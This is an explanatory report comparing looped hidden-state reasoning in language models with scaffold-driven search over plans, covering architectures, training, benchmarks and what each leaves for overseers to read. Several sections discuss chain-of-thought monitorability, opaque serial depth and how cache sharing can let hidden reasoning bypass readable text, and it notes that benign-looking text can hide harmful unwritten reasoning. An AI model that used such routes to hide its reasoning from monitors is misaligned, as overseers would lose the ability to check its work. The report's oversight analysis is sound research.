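# Internal looping and external search over plans in AI systems: what each means for capability and oversight

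## What is the difference between looping inside a model and searching over plans outside it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. After training has fixed its parameters, the people who run it can still choose how much computation it does on each problem, and more computation often brings better answers. Researchers call this *test-time computation*, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues recount in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) that interest in it grew quickly after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models that reason at length in writing before they answer.

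An AI system can use extra computation in a loop inside the network, which repeatedly processes its own intermediate numbers before producing any text. It can also use extra computation in a search outside the network, where an ordinary computer program prompts the model for many candidate plans, scores them and keeps the best. Written reasoning is between the two, because the model repeats its work, as in the loop, but in text that people can read.

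### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and runs the list through a stack of *layers*, each of which does arithmetic on it and passes the result to the next. The lists passed between layers are *hidden states*, and people cannot read them directly. One run of the input through all the layers is a *forward pass*, which produces the next token. The model adds that token to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text.

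Most of what the network has computed is lost when its hidden state is converted to a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token holds about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers holds about 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. These figures measure storage capacity, not how much useful information is stored.

*Chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer and then reads back, which gives it a working memory. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design in which numbers move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. So a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer of the next forward pass only as a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of dependent steps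 in such a model has to go through the text at some point.

Here, a *plan* is a sequence of steps meant to reach a goal. *Search* means proposing candidate plans with one part of the system, the *generator*, and scoring them with another, the *evaluator*. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) has the same two parts in its notation, a set of candidates and a mechanism that selects one of them. Both parts have to work, because if the evaluator rejects the right plan, the system does no better than if the generator had never produced it.

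This definition doesn't specify where the search takes place. A program can run it, a model can write it out, and in principle a network could do it in its hidden states without writing anything.

### Where the repetition happens

In the simplest kind of loop inside a network, called *recurrent depth*, the same block of layers runs several times within one forward pass. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) has eight layers, which unfold to 132 when its middle block runs 32 times. Another kind, *continuous thought*, loops over several forward passes. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced it under the name Coconut. The network takes its last hidden state as the next input, in the place where a token would normally go. Both kinds of loop pass numbers rather than text from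 one step to the next.

A chain of thought is a loop that passes text from one step to the next. Each forward pass adds a token, which later passes read along with everything before it. Longer reasoning therefore uses more of the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts this with recurrent depth, which adds computation without lengthening the sequence.

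The third kind of loop is run by a *scaffold*, or harness, which is ordinary software that decides when to call the model, what input to give it, and what to do with the output. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) defines a scaffold as a system that leaves the model fixed, calls it repeatedly, stores information between calls, and chooses later questions based on earlier answers. The information passed through this loop is mostly the text of candidate answers, along with the scores the program keeps for them. A simple scaffold samples several complete answers and selects one (*best-of-N*). A more elaborate one extends promising partial answers and drops the rest (*tree search*).

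These loops also differ in how much of their work can happen at once. Computation is *serial* when each step has to wait for the one before, and *parallel* when the steps can run at the same time. Adding up eight numbers takes seven additions, but four calculators working in parallel can finish in three rounds, doing four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure serial computation in essentially this way, by counting the rounds needed even with unlimited processors. They point out that a single forward pass of a transformer does a vast amount of parallel work but only a limited amount of serial work.

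Looping makes the user wait longer, whether the loop carries numbers or text, because each round must finish before the next can start. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), every extra loop requires another full pass through the shared layers, and the time spent on these passes grows in proportion to the number of loops.

Ten independent samples use ten times the computing of one sample but need not take much longer if the hardware can run them at the same time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on mathematics problems with a 32-billion-parameter model. One long chain of thought used tokens more efficiently, but a majority vote over parallel answers could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

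Parallel samples are a poor substitute for serial steps when each step depends on the last, which is why many scaffolds also work in rounds. Gai and colleagues analyse the problem of finding whether any path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. They prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and only a very short chain of thought cannot solve this problem in general, assuming a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. In their example, a scaffold solves it using a model that only answers whether a direct link runs from one given point to another. The scaffold provides the memory and the long series of dependent steps by keeping lists of the points it has visited and those it has still to explore, and working outwards until it finds the target or runs out of points.

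### One delivery route, worked three ways

Suppose a van makes a delivery in four legs, and on each leg the driver can take the motorway, the ring road or the town streets. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible plans. Each change of road between legs adds five minutes. The driving times in minutes are as follows.

| Leg | Motorway | Ring road | Town streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
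| 2 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | 17 |

Staying on the ring road throughout takes 49 minutes, and none of the 81 plans is faster. Taking the fastest road on every leg involves only 42 minutes of driving, but it requires three changes of road, which bring the total to 57.

**A looped model** reads the table and forms a hidden state. The looped layers process that state several times, receiving the table again on each pass, and the last layers turn the result into a written route. One efficient procedure would be to keep three numbers, the shortest total time in which the van can finish the current leg on each of the three roads. These would be 10, 12 and 15 after the first pass; 28, 24 and 29 after the second; 44, 37 and 38 after the third; and 53, 49 and 55 after the fourth. These twelve numbers would be enough to choose among 81 plans without listing any of them. Training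 might well produce a quite different procedure, and even if it produced this one, the twelve numbers would probably be scattered across a much longer list. The model writes out only the route, "ring road, four times".

Some real puzzle-solving systems work roughly this way. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes one, the Tiny Recursive Model, as a single small network that repeatedly refines a hidden reasoning state and its current answer.

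**A reasoning model** works through the problem in writing, generating each token after the ones before it. It might choose the fastest road for each leg and get 42 minutes, then remember to count the changes of road and correct the total to 57, then try the ring road and get 49. If the model stops there, it has compared two of the 81 plans and happens to be right. A more careful model could write out the same twelve numbers that the looped model might hold in its hidden state. The calculation would be the same, but anyone with the table could check it line by line.

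A scaffold calls the model ten times with the same request and gets ten routes, some of which may be identical. No call uses another's output, so they can run in parallel. A few lines of ordinary code then add up the minutes for each route, including the time for changing roads, and keep the route with the lowest total.

The chance that the best route is among the ten samples depends on the generator. It would be about 12% if the model picked roads at random, and about 89% if the model found the best route one time in five. Zhang and colleagues call this chance *coverage*, and they treat picking the right candidate as a separate requirement. In the table, for example, an evaluator that left out the five-minute penalty would score the 57-minute route at 42 and rank it above the ring road. Taking more samples would make this mistake more likely, because the 57-minute route would be more likely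 to appear among the candidates.

The program could score all 81 plans without the model. But if there were twenty legs with three options at each, there would be about 3.5 billion plans, and a model that proposes good candidates would start to be useful.

The three methods can be combined. For example, a scaffold can call a reasoning model that loops inside each forward pass. Geiping and colleagues present recurrent depth as another way to improve models, compatible with longer written reasoning and larger networks.

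### Two meanings of "internal"

The literature uses "internal" in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on chess and other games, calls planning internal when the model develops the plan in its own written context, as in a chain of thought. In the paper's "internal search", a model trained for the task writes out a whole tree of moves and evaluations as text, and then its choice, within a single call. In its "external search", a program steers the exploration while the model supplies moves and values.

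Zhang and colleagues similarly use "internal scaling" to mean training a model to decide for itself how long to reason, with o1 and R1 as the leading examples. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) still classifies o1 as internal scaling. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) describes internal methods differently, as ones that change how much the model computes without explicitly adjusting the number of samples or reasoning steps. That description is closer to hidden computation.

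Schultz and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues distinguish internal from external by whether the model or a program around it runs the loop. That distinction is reasonable for engineers, but it doesn't help someone overseeing the system tell a written search tree from an unreadable hidden state, because it puts both in the same category. From here on, this report uses "internal" only for computation that the model does not write out. The reasoning model that corrected its route from 57 minutes to 49 did so in writing, so its work does not count as internal here, although Schultz and colleagues would call it internal.

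### The record that each loop leaves

Suppose the system misreads the 13 minutes for the ring road on leg three as 31 and recommends a slower route. If the model reasoned in writing, the wrong figure will probably appear in the text. If a scaffold made the choice, its log holds the candidates and their scores, and a reader can redo the sums. If a looped model worked out the route in hidden states, the overseer has only the table, the answer and those states, which are long lists of numbers. All three could use the same amount of extra computation.

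Researchers have begun to measure this difference as *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a system can do between two points that people can read. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) work out how it varies between designs in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A model that reasons in ordinary text has the opaque depth of one forward pass, however much it writes, even if it keeps text notes or exchanges text messages with other models. In a looped model, doubling the number of rounds through the same layers roughly doubles the serial computation that nobody can read.

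Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought gives an incomplete picture of a model's reasoning, and that harmless-looking text can accompany harmful reasoning that the model never wrote down. A scaffold's log is incomplete too. It shows which ten routes the model proposed and how each scored, but unless the model also wrote out its reasons, whatever led it to propose those ten happened inside its forward passes and isn't in the log.

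## How does a model loop its thinking internally?

An ordinary forward pass has a fixed length. A language model with 24 layers puts every token through all 24, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a hard calculation. Recurrent depth makes that length adjustable by applying one shared block of layers repeatedly. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues applied it at a much larger scale, training a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens.

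### One forward pass, step by step

Their network has three parts: an opening *prelude*, a *core* that repeats, and a closing *coda*. If x is the input and r is the number of loops, a forward pass goes like this:

- e = P(x). The two layers of the prelude turn the input tokens into hidden states, e.
- s₀ ~ N(0, σ²I). The looped state, s, starts as noise, which means random numbers drawn from a bell curve.
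- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r. The four layers of the core take the previous state and the encoded input, and produce the next state.
- p = C(sᵣ). The two layers of the coda turn the final state into a probability for each possible next token.

The third line is the loop. The core starts each pass by joining e to the current state and multiplying the result by a matrix that brings it back to the normal width. Without this *input injection*, the state would have to store the question as well as the intermediate work.

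In the four-leg delivery, suppose e holds the table of driving times and s₁ holds the best times for finishing the first leg on each road, which are 10, 12 and 15 minutes. To find the best time for finishing the second leg on the ring road, the core would compare 12 + 12 = 24 with 10 + 5 + 12 = 27 and 15 + 5 + 12 = 32, and keep 24. This problem suits a repeated block because the third and fourth legs need the same rule with different rows of the table. One block of layers could handle them all if it received the table each time, while an ordinary network would need a separate copy of the rule in different layers for each leg.

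Geiping and colleagues drew on earlier work when they started the loop from noise. In that work, random starting states and input injection both made loops more stable and more likely to settle into the same final state wherever they began.

### More depth from the same parameters

With r loops, a token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. Four loops make 20 layers, and 32 loops make the 132 mentioned earlier. The number of parameters is the same in both cases because each loop uses the same four core layers.

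Looping saves the memory that extra parameters would need and reduces traffic between chips, but each extra pass through the core takes as much computation as the one before. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training their model took about as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter transformer. Running it with many loops can take as much as running an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model.

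### Training a loop

Geiping and colleagues picked a random number of loops for each training sequence, because there would be little reason to expect a core trained with a fixed number of loops to work with other numbers. They sampled the number of loops as r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1, where τ comes from a normal distribution with mean log r̄ − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2. The average is r̄ + 1 loops, but most draws fall below it and a few are far above it.

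Training a model through long loops can take a lot of memory. Training works backwards from the error in a prediction to find how each parameter contributed to it, and the resulting corrections are called *gradients*. The computer has to keep the intermediate results of every step it works back through. Geiping and colleagues worked back through only the last eight loops, so the memory needed for training stayed the same however long the loop ran. When a sequence ran for 40 loops, the first 32 still affected the answer, but no gradient passed through them.

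This shortcut works partly because the loops share their parameters, so an update computed from the last eight loops also changes the first 32. The prelude also still gets trained, since its output e enters every loop. But training can't directly trace an error in the fortieth loop back to a mistake in the third.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used a simpler layout for their Ouro models, repeating the whole stack of layers with no separate prelude or coda. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter model has 48, so four loops run the equivalent of 96 and 192 layers. They started training with eight loops but cut the number to four because the error spiked and the gradients swung back and forth. They suspect that small disturbances grew as the gradients passed back through so many repetitions.

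These two models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to show which design choices matter. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the choices one at a time on models trained from scratch on the same data. Each looped model stored 28 layers and applied 112 by repeating some or all of them. The Ouro-style version ran all 28 layers four times. The version based on Geiping and colleagues' design ran eight opening layers once, a core of 12 layers eight times, and eight closing layers once.

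Separate opening and closing layers helped most with reasoning. Input injection helped with tasks that depend on details in the prompt, but it lowered some mathematics scores. Starting from noise brought no consistent benefit, so it looks like the most dispensable part of the original design, at least for models of this size.

### Deciding when to stop

A fixed number of loops wastes computation on easy tokens. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could stop looping early without extra training. After each loop, they calculated the probabilities for the next token and stopped if these had barely changed since the previous loop. They measured the change with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and stopped when it fell below 0.0005. The model took about 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school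 mathematics.

Ouro has a trained part for this job, called an *exit gate*. After loop t, the gate takes the hidden state and produces a number λₜ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of stopping now if the model has not stopped already. The chance of stopping at exactly loop t is then

p(t) = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁),

and the final loop gets whatever probability remains. For example, suppose the gate produces 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first three of four loops. The chances of stopping at each loop are 10%, 45%, 36% and 9%, and the running total is 10%, 55%, 91% and 100%. The model stops at the first loop where the running total reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. A threshold of 50% would stop it after two loops, and a threshold of 90% after three. The operator can change the threshold at any time without retraining the model.

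During the main training, Zhu and colleagues had the model make a prediction after every loop. They then minimised

Σₜ p(t) ℓₜ − β H(p),

where ℓₜ is the error of the prediction after loop t. The first term is the average error, weighted by the chance of stopping at each loop. The second contains the *entropy*, H(p) = −Σₜ p(t) log p(t), which measures how evenly the gate spreads its probability over the loops. It is zero when the gate always picks the same loop, and highest, at about 1.39 for four loops, when all of them are equally likely. In the example above it is about 1.17.

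Without the entropy term, the gate would end up always using the last loop. Later loops usually make better predictions, so training shifts probability towards them. They then count for more in the average error, so they get more training, improve further and draw still more probability. Rewarding entropy keeps the earlier loops in use long enough for the gate to respond to the difficulty of the token. Zhu and colleagues lowered β, which sets the strength of this reward, from 0.1 to 0.05 after the first phase because the pull towards equal probabilities was interfering with the training of the predictions.

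A second stage trains only the gate. For each token, Zhu and colleagues measured I, the reduction in error from an extra loop, and set the gate's target probability of continuing to 1 / (1 + e^(−50(I − 0.005))). An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of about 99%. But an extra loop with no improvement still gives a target of 44%, so the target never strongly favors stopping. Stopping depends largely on the running total, in which several moderate chances of stopping soon add up.

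The trained gate was the best stopping method tested. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it reached 66% accuracy with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% for the gate without its second stage. However, a simple rule that ended the looping once the hidden state had almost stopped changing came within one or two percentage points of the trained gate at moderate numbers of loops. Being able to stop early seems to provide most of the benefit, and learning when to stop adds less.

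### What looping costs

Loops take up memory as well as adding to the delay before every token. Transformers look back at earlier tokens through an operation called *attention*. For this, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far. They are kept in the *KV cache* so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. In a looped model, the same layer produces different keys and values on each pass. A standard implementation keeps them all, so the cache grows in proportion to the number of loops, as *LoopCoder-v2* points out.

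The smaller Ouro model, for example, has 24 layers with a width of 2,048 numbers, so one loop stores about 2 × 24 × 2,048 ≈ 98,000 numbers for each token, and four loops store about 393,000. At two bytes per number, a text of 10,000 tokens needs nearly 8 gigabytes, while the model's parameters need less than 3.

Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to shrink the cache. Their model needed separate keys and values for all four loops while processing the prompt. When it kept only those from the fourth loop while writing, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 78.92 to 78.85. Keeping only those from the first loop cut the score to 18.73. Geiping and colleagues limited the cache to 16 loops' worth of keys and values, so that the 17th loop overwrote the first, and found no loss on the two tests they ran.

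A more radical solution is to change the loop so that its passes can run in parallel. *LoopCoder-v2* uses a design called the parallel loop transformer, in which each loop after the first starts from the previous loop's result for the previous token, which is already available. The later loops also share the first loop's cache and add only a 64-token window of their own. This keeps delay and memory use close to those of a model without loops.

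The drawback of this design is that each token gets its neighbour's hidden state instead of its own. *LoopCoder-v2* reports that this mismatch stays about the same size on every loop while each extra loop helps less, and that two loops worked better than three or four.

Varying the number of loops also causes practical problems. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. The fast software that usually generates these answers is designed for models in which every token takes the same path through the network, but the path varies when a model can stop looping early. They tried two workarounds and neither improved the model, though they suspect that models this small had little left to gain.

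### Puzzle solvers and converted models

Some much smaller networks use recurrent depth to solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Each loop revises the whole grid at once, rather than writing out an answer token by token. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from 2025, keeps two hidden states and updates one at every step and the other only after several steps. The slow state is meant to guide the fast one, roughly as a plan guides detailed work. The Tiny Recursive Model, described earlier, solves puzzles with a single small network. The two-speed idea hasn't transferred well to language so far. When Huang and colleagues gave looped language models separate fast and slow states, the results were mixed or worse.

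Developers can also add loops to an already trained model. Zhu and colleagues describe one such method, the Relaxed Recursive Transformer, which converts an ordinary model into a shared block that repeats, then adds a small set of extra parameters for each pass. These parameters let the passes do slightly different things, as the original layers did.

### Carrying hidden states from one token to the next

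The language models described so far loop within a token. They start each new token from the first layer, with new noise in Geiping and colleagues' design. Their layers can attend to earlier tokens through the KV cache, but in the standard arrangement each loop attends only to what the same loop stored. So, as in an ordinary transformer, information can move from later layers back to earlier ones only as written text. In the model with 32 loops, a chain of hidden steps can be at most 132 layers long, however many tokens the model writes.

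Continuous thought removes this limit by feeding the model's last hidden state back in as the next input. In Coconut, the 2024 method from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, a special marker after the question switches the model into this hidden mode, and a second marker switches it back to writing. The researchers used a fixed number of hidden steps, which worked about as well as training a small classifier to decide when to switch back.

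A pre-trained model has never taken hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Coconut's training began with ordinary written reasoning and replaced it with continuous thoughts one step at a time. On the delivery problem, the first stage would train the model to write out the calculation for all four legs. The next would replace the calculation for leg one with a continuous thought and train the model to write out the other three. By the last stage, no written steps would remain. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the error at stage k as −log p(steps k+1 to M | hₖ, x), where M is the number of written steps, hₖ is the latest continuous thought and x is the question.

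This error measures only how well the hidden state helps the model write what comes next. The first continuous thought doesn't have to contain the calculation for leg one, so it may not correspond to the step it replaced. However, CODI, a later method that *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares with Coconut, trains the model to bring its hidden states at certain steps close to those of a model that reasons in writing.

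Coconut is slow to train. Ordinary training processes all the tokens of a text at once, since the text is known in advance. But nobody knows the right hidden states in advance, so a model with n continuous thoughts needs n + 1 forward passes, one after another. The original experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, found a cheaper way to send hidden states back, and they kept the written tokens as well. Their model writes a token at every step, as usual. The input to the next step then combines that token with the previous top hidden state:

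input = (W_H hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(W_G eₜ).

Here hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state, eₜ is the list of numbers that represents the token, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The token therefore turns each part of the hidden state up or down. This adds less than 1% to the computation of a forward pass, because the model has already computed the hidden state and would otherwise have discarded it.

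Training again needs hidden states that don't exist yet, so Wang and colleagues run the whole text through the network more than once. After an ordinary first pass, they move each hidden state one place to the right, combine it with the token there, and process all the positions together in a second pass. A third pass repeats this with the new states.

Wang and colleagues used a single pass for the first 75% of training, two passes for the next 22% and three for the last 3%, which raised the total computation by 28%. A model trained with no more than two passes became unstable when its feedback ran for longer than it had in training, but one with the small share of three-pass training stayed stable even after 1,000 rounds. They don't know why three passes are enough, and their largest model had only 1 billion parameters.

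### How long the hidden chain can get

A 24-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 24,000 layers of dependent work, whether it is an ordinary model or a full-bandwidth transformer. In the ordinary model, the result has to pass through a written token every 24 layers. The full-bandwidth transformer has a second route that bypasses the text. Counting layers gives a rough comparison of the longest chain of work that nobody can read in each model.

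| Model | Layers for each token | Longest hidden chain over 1,000 written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with 24 layers | 24 | 24 |
| Ouro, 24 layers with four loops | 96 | 96 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model with 32 loops | 132 | 132 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer with 24 layers | 24 | 24,000 |

In Coconut, the chain of unreadable computation grows with the number of continuous thoughts, so a 12-layer model that takes six of them can do about 72 layers of it. Sheffield and colleagues therefore treat looped transformers as a significant change, but a less extreme one than designs that can carry hidden states through a whole context window.

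The figure of 24,000 is an upper limit, and Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that their model stayed far below it. They wanted to rebuild the KV cache of an earlier conversation from its text alone, without repeating the slow token-by-token process. On four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, three passes over the text recovered the cache to within about 1.2%. The rebuilt cache led to the same choice of next token 99.88% of the time. Three passes allow only 3 × 24 = 72 layers of dependent work, so the reconstruction should have failed if longer hidden chains had contributed much. But this was only four examples, and the model had never trained with more than three passes, so it had little chance to learn to use longer chains. A model trained for longer with feedback might use many more of the available steps.

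The limit on how much hidden work a looped model can do in a row also has a weakness, which comes from methods for saving memory. When Ouro keeps only the keys and values from its fourth loop, the first loop on the next token reads results that have already been through the earlier loops. Information can then move from later loops back to earlier ones without passing through text, so a hidden chain can continue from token to token. The same happens in Geiping and colleagues' model when the 17th loop overwrites the data from the first. Sheffield and colleagues cite a post about this on the online forum LessWrong, *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026). To work out how much hidden work a looped model can do in a row, an overseer would therefore need to know which loops share their stored data as well as how many loops there are. This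 matters for systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which some reports suggest has a looped design.

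## What has internal looping added to capability?

Most of the evidence on looping comes from language models with fewer than four billion parameters. A looped model usually beats an ordinary model with the same number of stored parameters, but it also does much more computation. When both are trained with the same amount of compute, the looped model's advantage shrinks, and it often does worse.

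### Higher scores from the same parameters

Geiping and colleagues trained their 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing, then tested it with different numbers of loops. Guessing would score about 25% on each test.

| Test (% correct) | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
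| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

After 8 loops, the model was close to its best score on SciQ but still no better than guessing on MMLU. Going from 16 loops to 32 nearly doubled the computation but changed every score in the table by less than a point.

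To separate the effect of looping from the effect of the data, Geiping and colleagues trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on the first 180 billion tokens of the same data. After that much training, the looped model scored 10.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the ordinary model scored 2.2%. Their scores were much closer on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, at 52.9% and 51.8%.

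The twin stored as many parameters but did only about a ninth as much computation per token in training. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack a comparison with ordinary models given equal training computation. Their results do allow a rough one, with a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 that was also trained on 800 billion tokens and would have taken about the same computation. It scored 59.5% on MMLU, while the looped model scored 31.4%. The looped model did better on GSM8K, with 35% to 43% depending on the prompt format against 32%, and on the programming problems of HumanEval, with 23% against 18%. The two models learned from different data, which could explain much of these differences. Still, later experiments with better controls also found that looped models did worse on stored knowledge and better on multi-step problems.

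### Ouro against larger models

Zhu and colleagues trained the two Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many, and compared them with ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters. The table gives scores for the base versions, before any training in long written reasoning, with Ouro running four loops.

| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
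| Training tokens | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion | 12 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 | 46.3 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping makes parameters two to three times as effective. This helps on devices with little memory, such as phones and cheap graphics cards, but it doesn't mean Ouro needs less computation to answer. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through more than 5 billion, so the smaller Ouro uses slightly more computation per token than the 4-billion-parameter model it roughly matches in performance.

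Ouro compares better on training computation. Qwen3 4B was trained on nearly five times as many tokens as Ouro 1.4B, which by a rough count needed about half the computation. But the models' training data also differed. Ouro's last stage of pre-training included a large collection of questions with worked solutions, which probably helped on mathematics tests. Ouro 2.6B beats Qwen3 8B by almost 29 points on MATH-500 but trails it slightly on GSM8K, which would be odd if looping were the main reason for Ouro's mathematics results. MATH-500 was also the only test in the table that Zhu and colleagues ran with their own software instead of a public package.

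They also trained "Thinking" versions, which loop and also write out long chains of thought. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller one scored 65.0% and Qwen3 4B scored 61.3%. On the 2025 problems, the smaller one scored 46.3% and Qwen3 4B scored 51.3%. The larger one scored 8 points lower than Qwen3 8B on the 2024 problems and 16 points lower on the 2025 problems, but slightly higher on a set of olympiad problems.

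### Using knowledge and storing it

To find out what the loops contribute, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on synthetic data, so that they could control exactly what each model had a chance to learn.

They first tested storage. They made up biographies of between 20,000 and 500,000 people, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on each biography 1,000 times. They used the probabilities that a model gave to the right details to calculate how many bits of information it had memorised. Models with four loops and models with none both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

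They then tested whether a model could use what it knew. Each problem was a nested arithmetic expression such as (a × b) + c, in which all the results wrap around at 23, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. The model had to give the answer at once, with no written working. It needed only a small table of arithmetic facts, but it had to apply them many times in the right order. On expressions with 24 operations, the results were:

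| Stored layers | Loops | Layers run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 11.0% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 34.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 35.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 92.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 78.0% |

The last four models run the same number of layers, so they do about the same computation, and the best of them stores a quarter as many layers as the ordinary 12-layer model. Each result is the best of three training runs, so small gaps are hard to interpret. Looping didn't always give better results, since the ordinary 12-layer model reached 94.4% on expressions with 16 operations and beat the six-layer loop.

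A third experiment used facts about invented people, such as who teaches whom, and asked questions that required combining three of these facts. Looped models learned to answer from fewer examples than an ordinary model of the same size. With four loops, they also learned faster than an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation, though Zhu and colleagues caution that they may not have tuned that ordinary model well enough.

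A plausible explanation is that looping lets a network return to facts stored in earlier layers. Suppose a question asks for the teacher of Anna's instructor. The network has to identify the instructor before it can look up the instructor's teacher. If an ordinary network stores the teacher's identity in an earlier layer than the instructor's, it can't go back to that layer once it has identified the instructor. A looped network runs the layer again, so it can look up the teacher on the next pass.

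Zhu and colleagues also prove that loops can, in principle, chain facts quickly. Their proof concerns the problem Gai and colleagues gave their scaffold, which is to find a path through a network of one-way links. If the hidden state records every pair of points connected by a short path, one loop can join those paths end to end and roughly double the distance covered. A path of 16 links needs at most 1 + log₂ 16 = 5 loops, while following one link at a time would take 16 steps. The proof assumes a simplified model in which every token can use information from every other token, so Ouro may work differently.

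The results on real exam questions are less clear-cut. On MMLU, increasing the loops from one to four raised Ouro 1.4B's accuracy from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% in formal logic, but only from 36% to 39% in "global facts". Zhu and colleagues take this as support for their distinction between using knowledge and storing it. But high-school geography rose from 44% to 82% and psychology from 42% to 84%, although both depend heavily on remembered facts. Abstract algebra gained only 9 points. Part of the problem is that stopping Ouro after one loop leaves its calculation unfinished, which makes it a poor stand-in for an ordinary model.

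### What one loop is worth

A developer with a fixed amount of computation could use it to run the same layer again or to run a new one. Both take the same amount, so the choice depends on how much the repeated layer adds.

Zhu and colleagues found that models with new layers did better on general tests than models that reused layers by looping. They trained looped models with 53 million to 1.36 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, alongside ordinary models that ran the same number of layers without sharing any. With four loops, the looped models scored an average of 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points lower across six tests. The gap was smaller for the larger models.

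Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the difference. They trained 116 models, all of which ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary ones had 20 separate layers. The looped ones had two opening and two closing layers, with a core of eight, four or two layers that ran two, four or eight times. A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data, and theirs adds a term for looping:

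L = E + A (N₁ + r^φ N₂)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

L is the error in predicting the next token, N₁ is the number of parameters that run once, N₂ is the number that run repeatedly, r is the number of loops and D is the number of training tokens. The fit to the 116 models determines the other values. The important one is φ, which measures how much the extra runs add. If φ were 1, running a layer four times would be as good as having four different layers, and if it were 0, the extra runs would add nothing.

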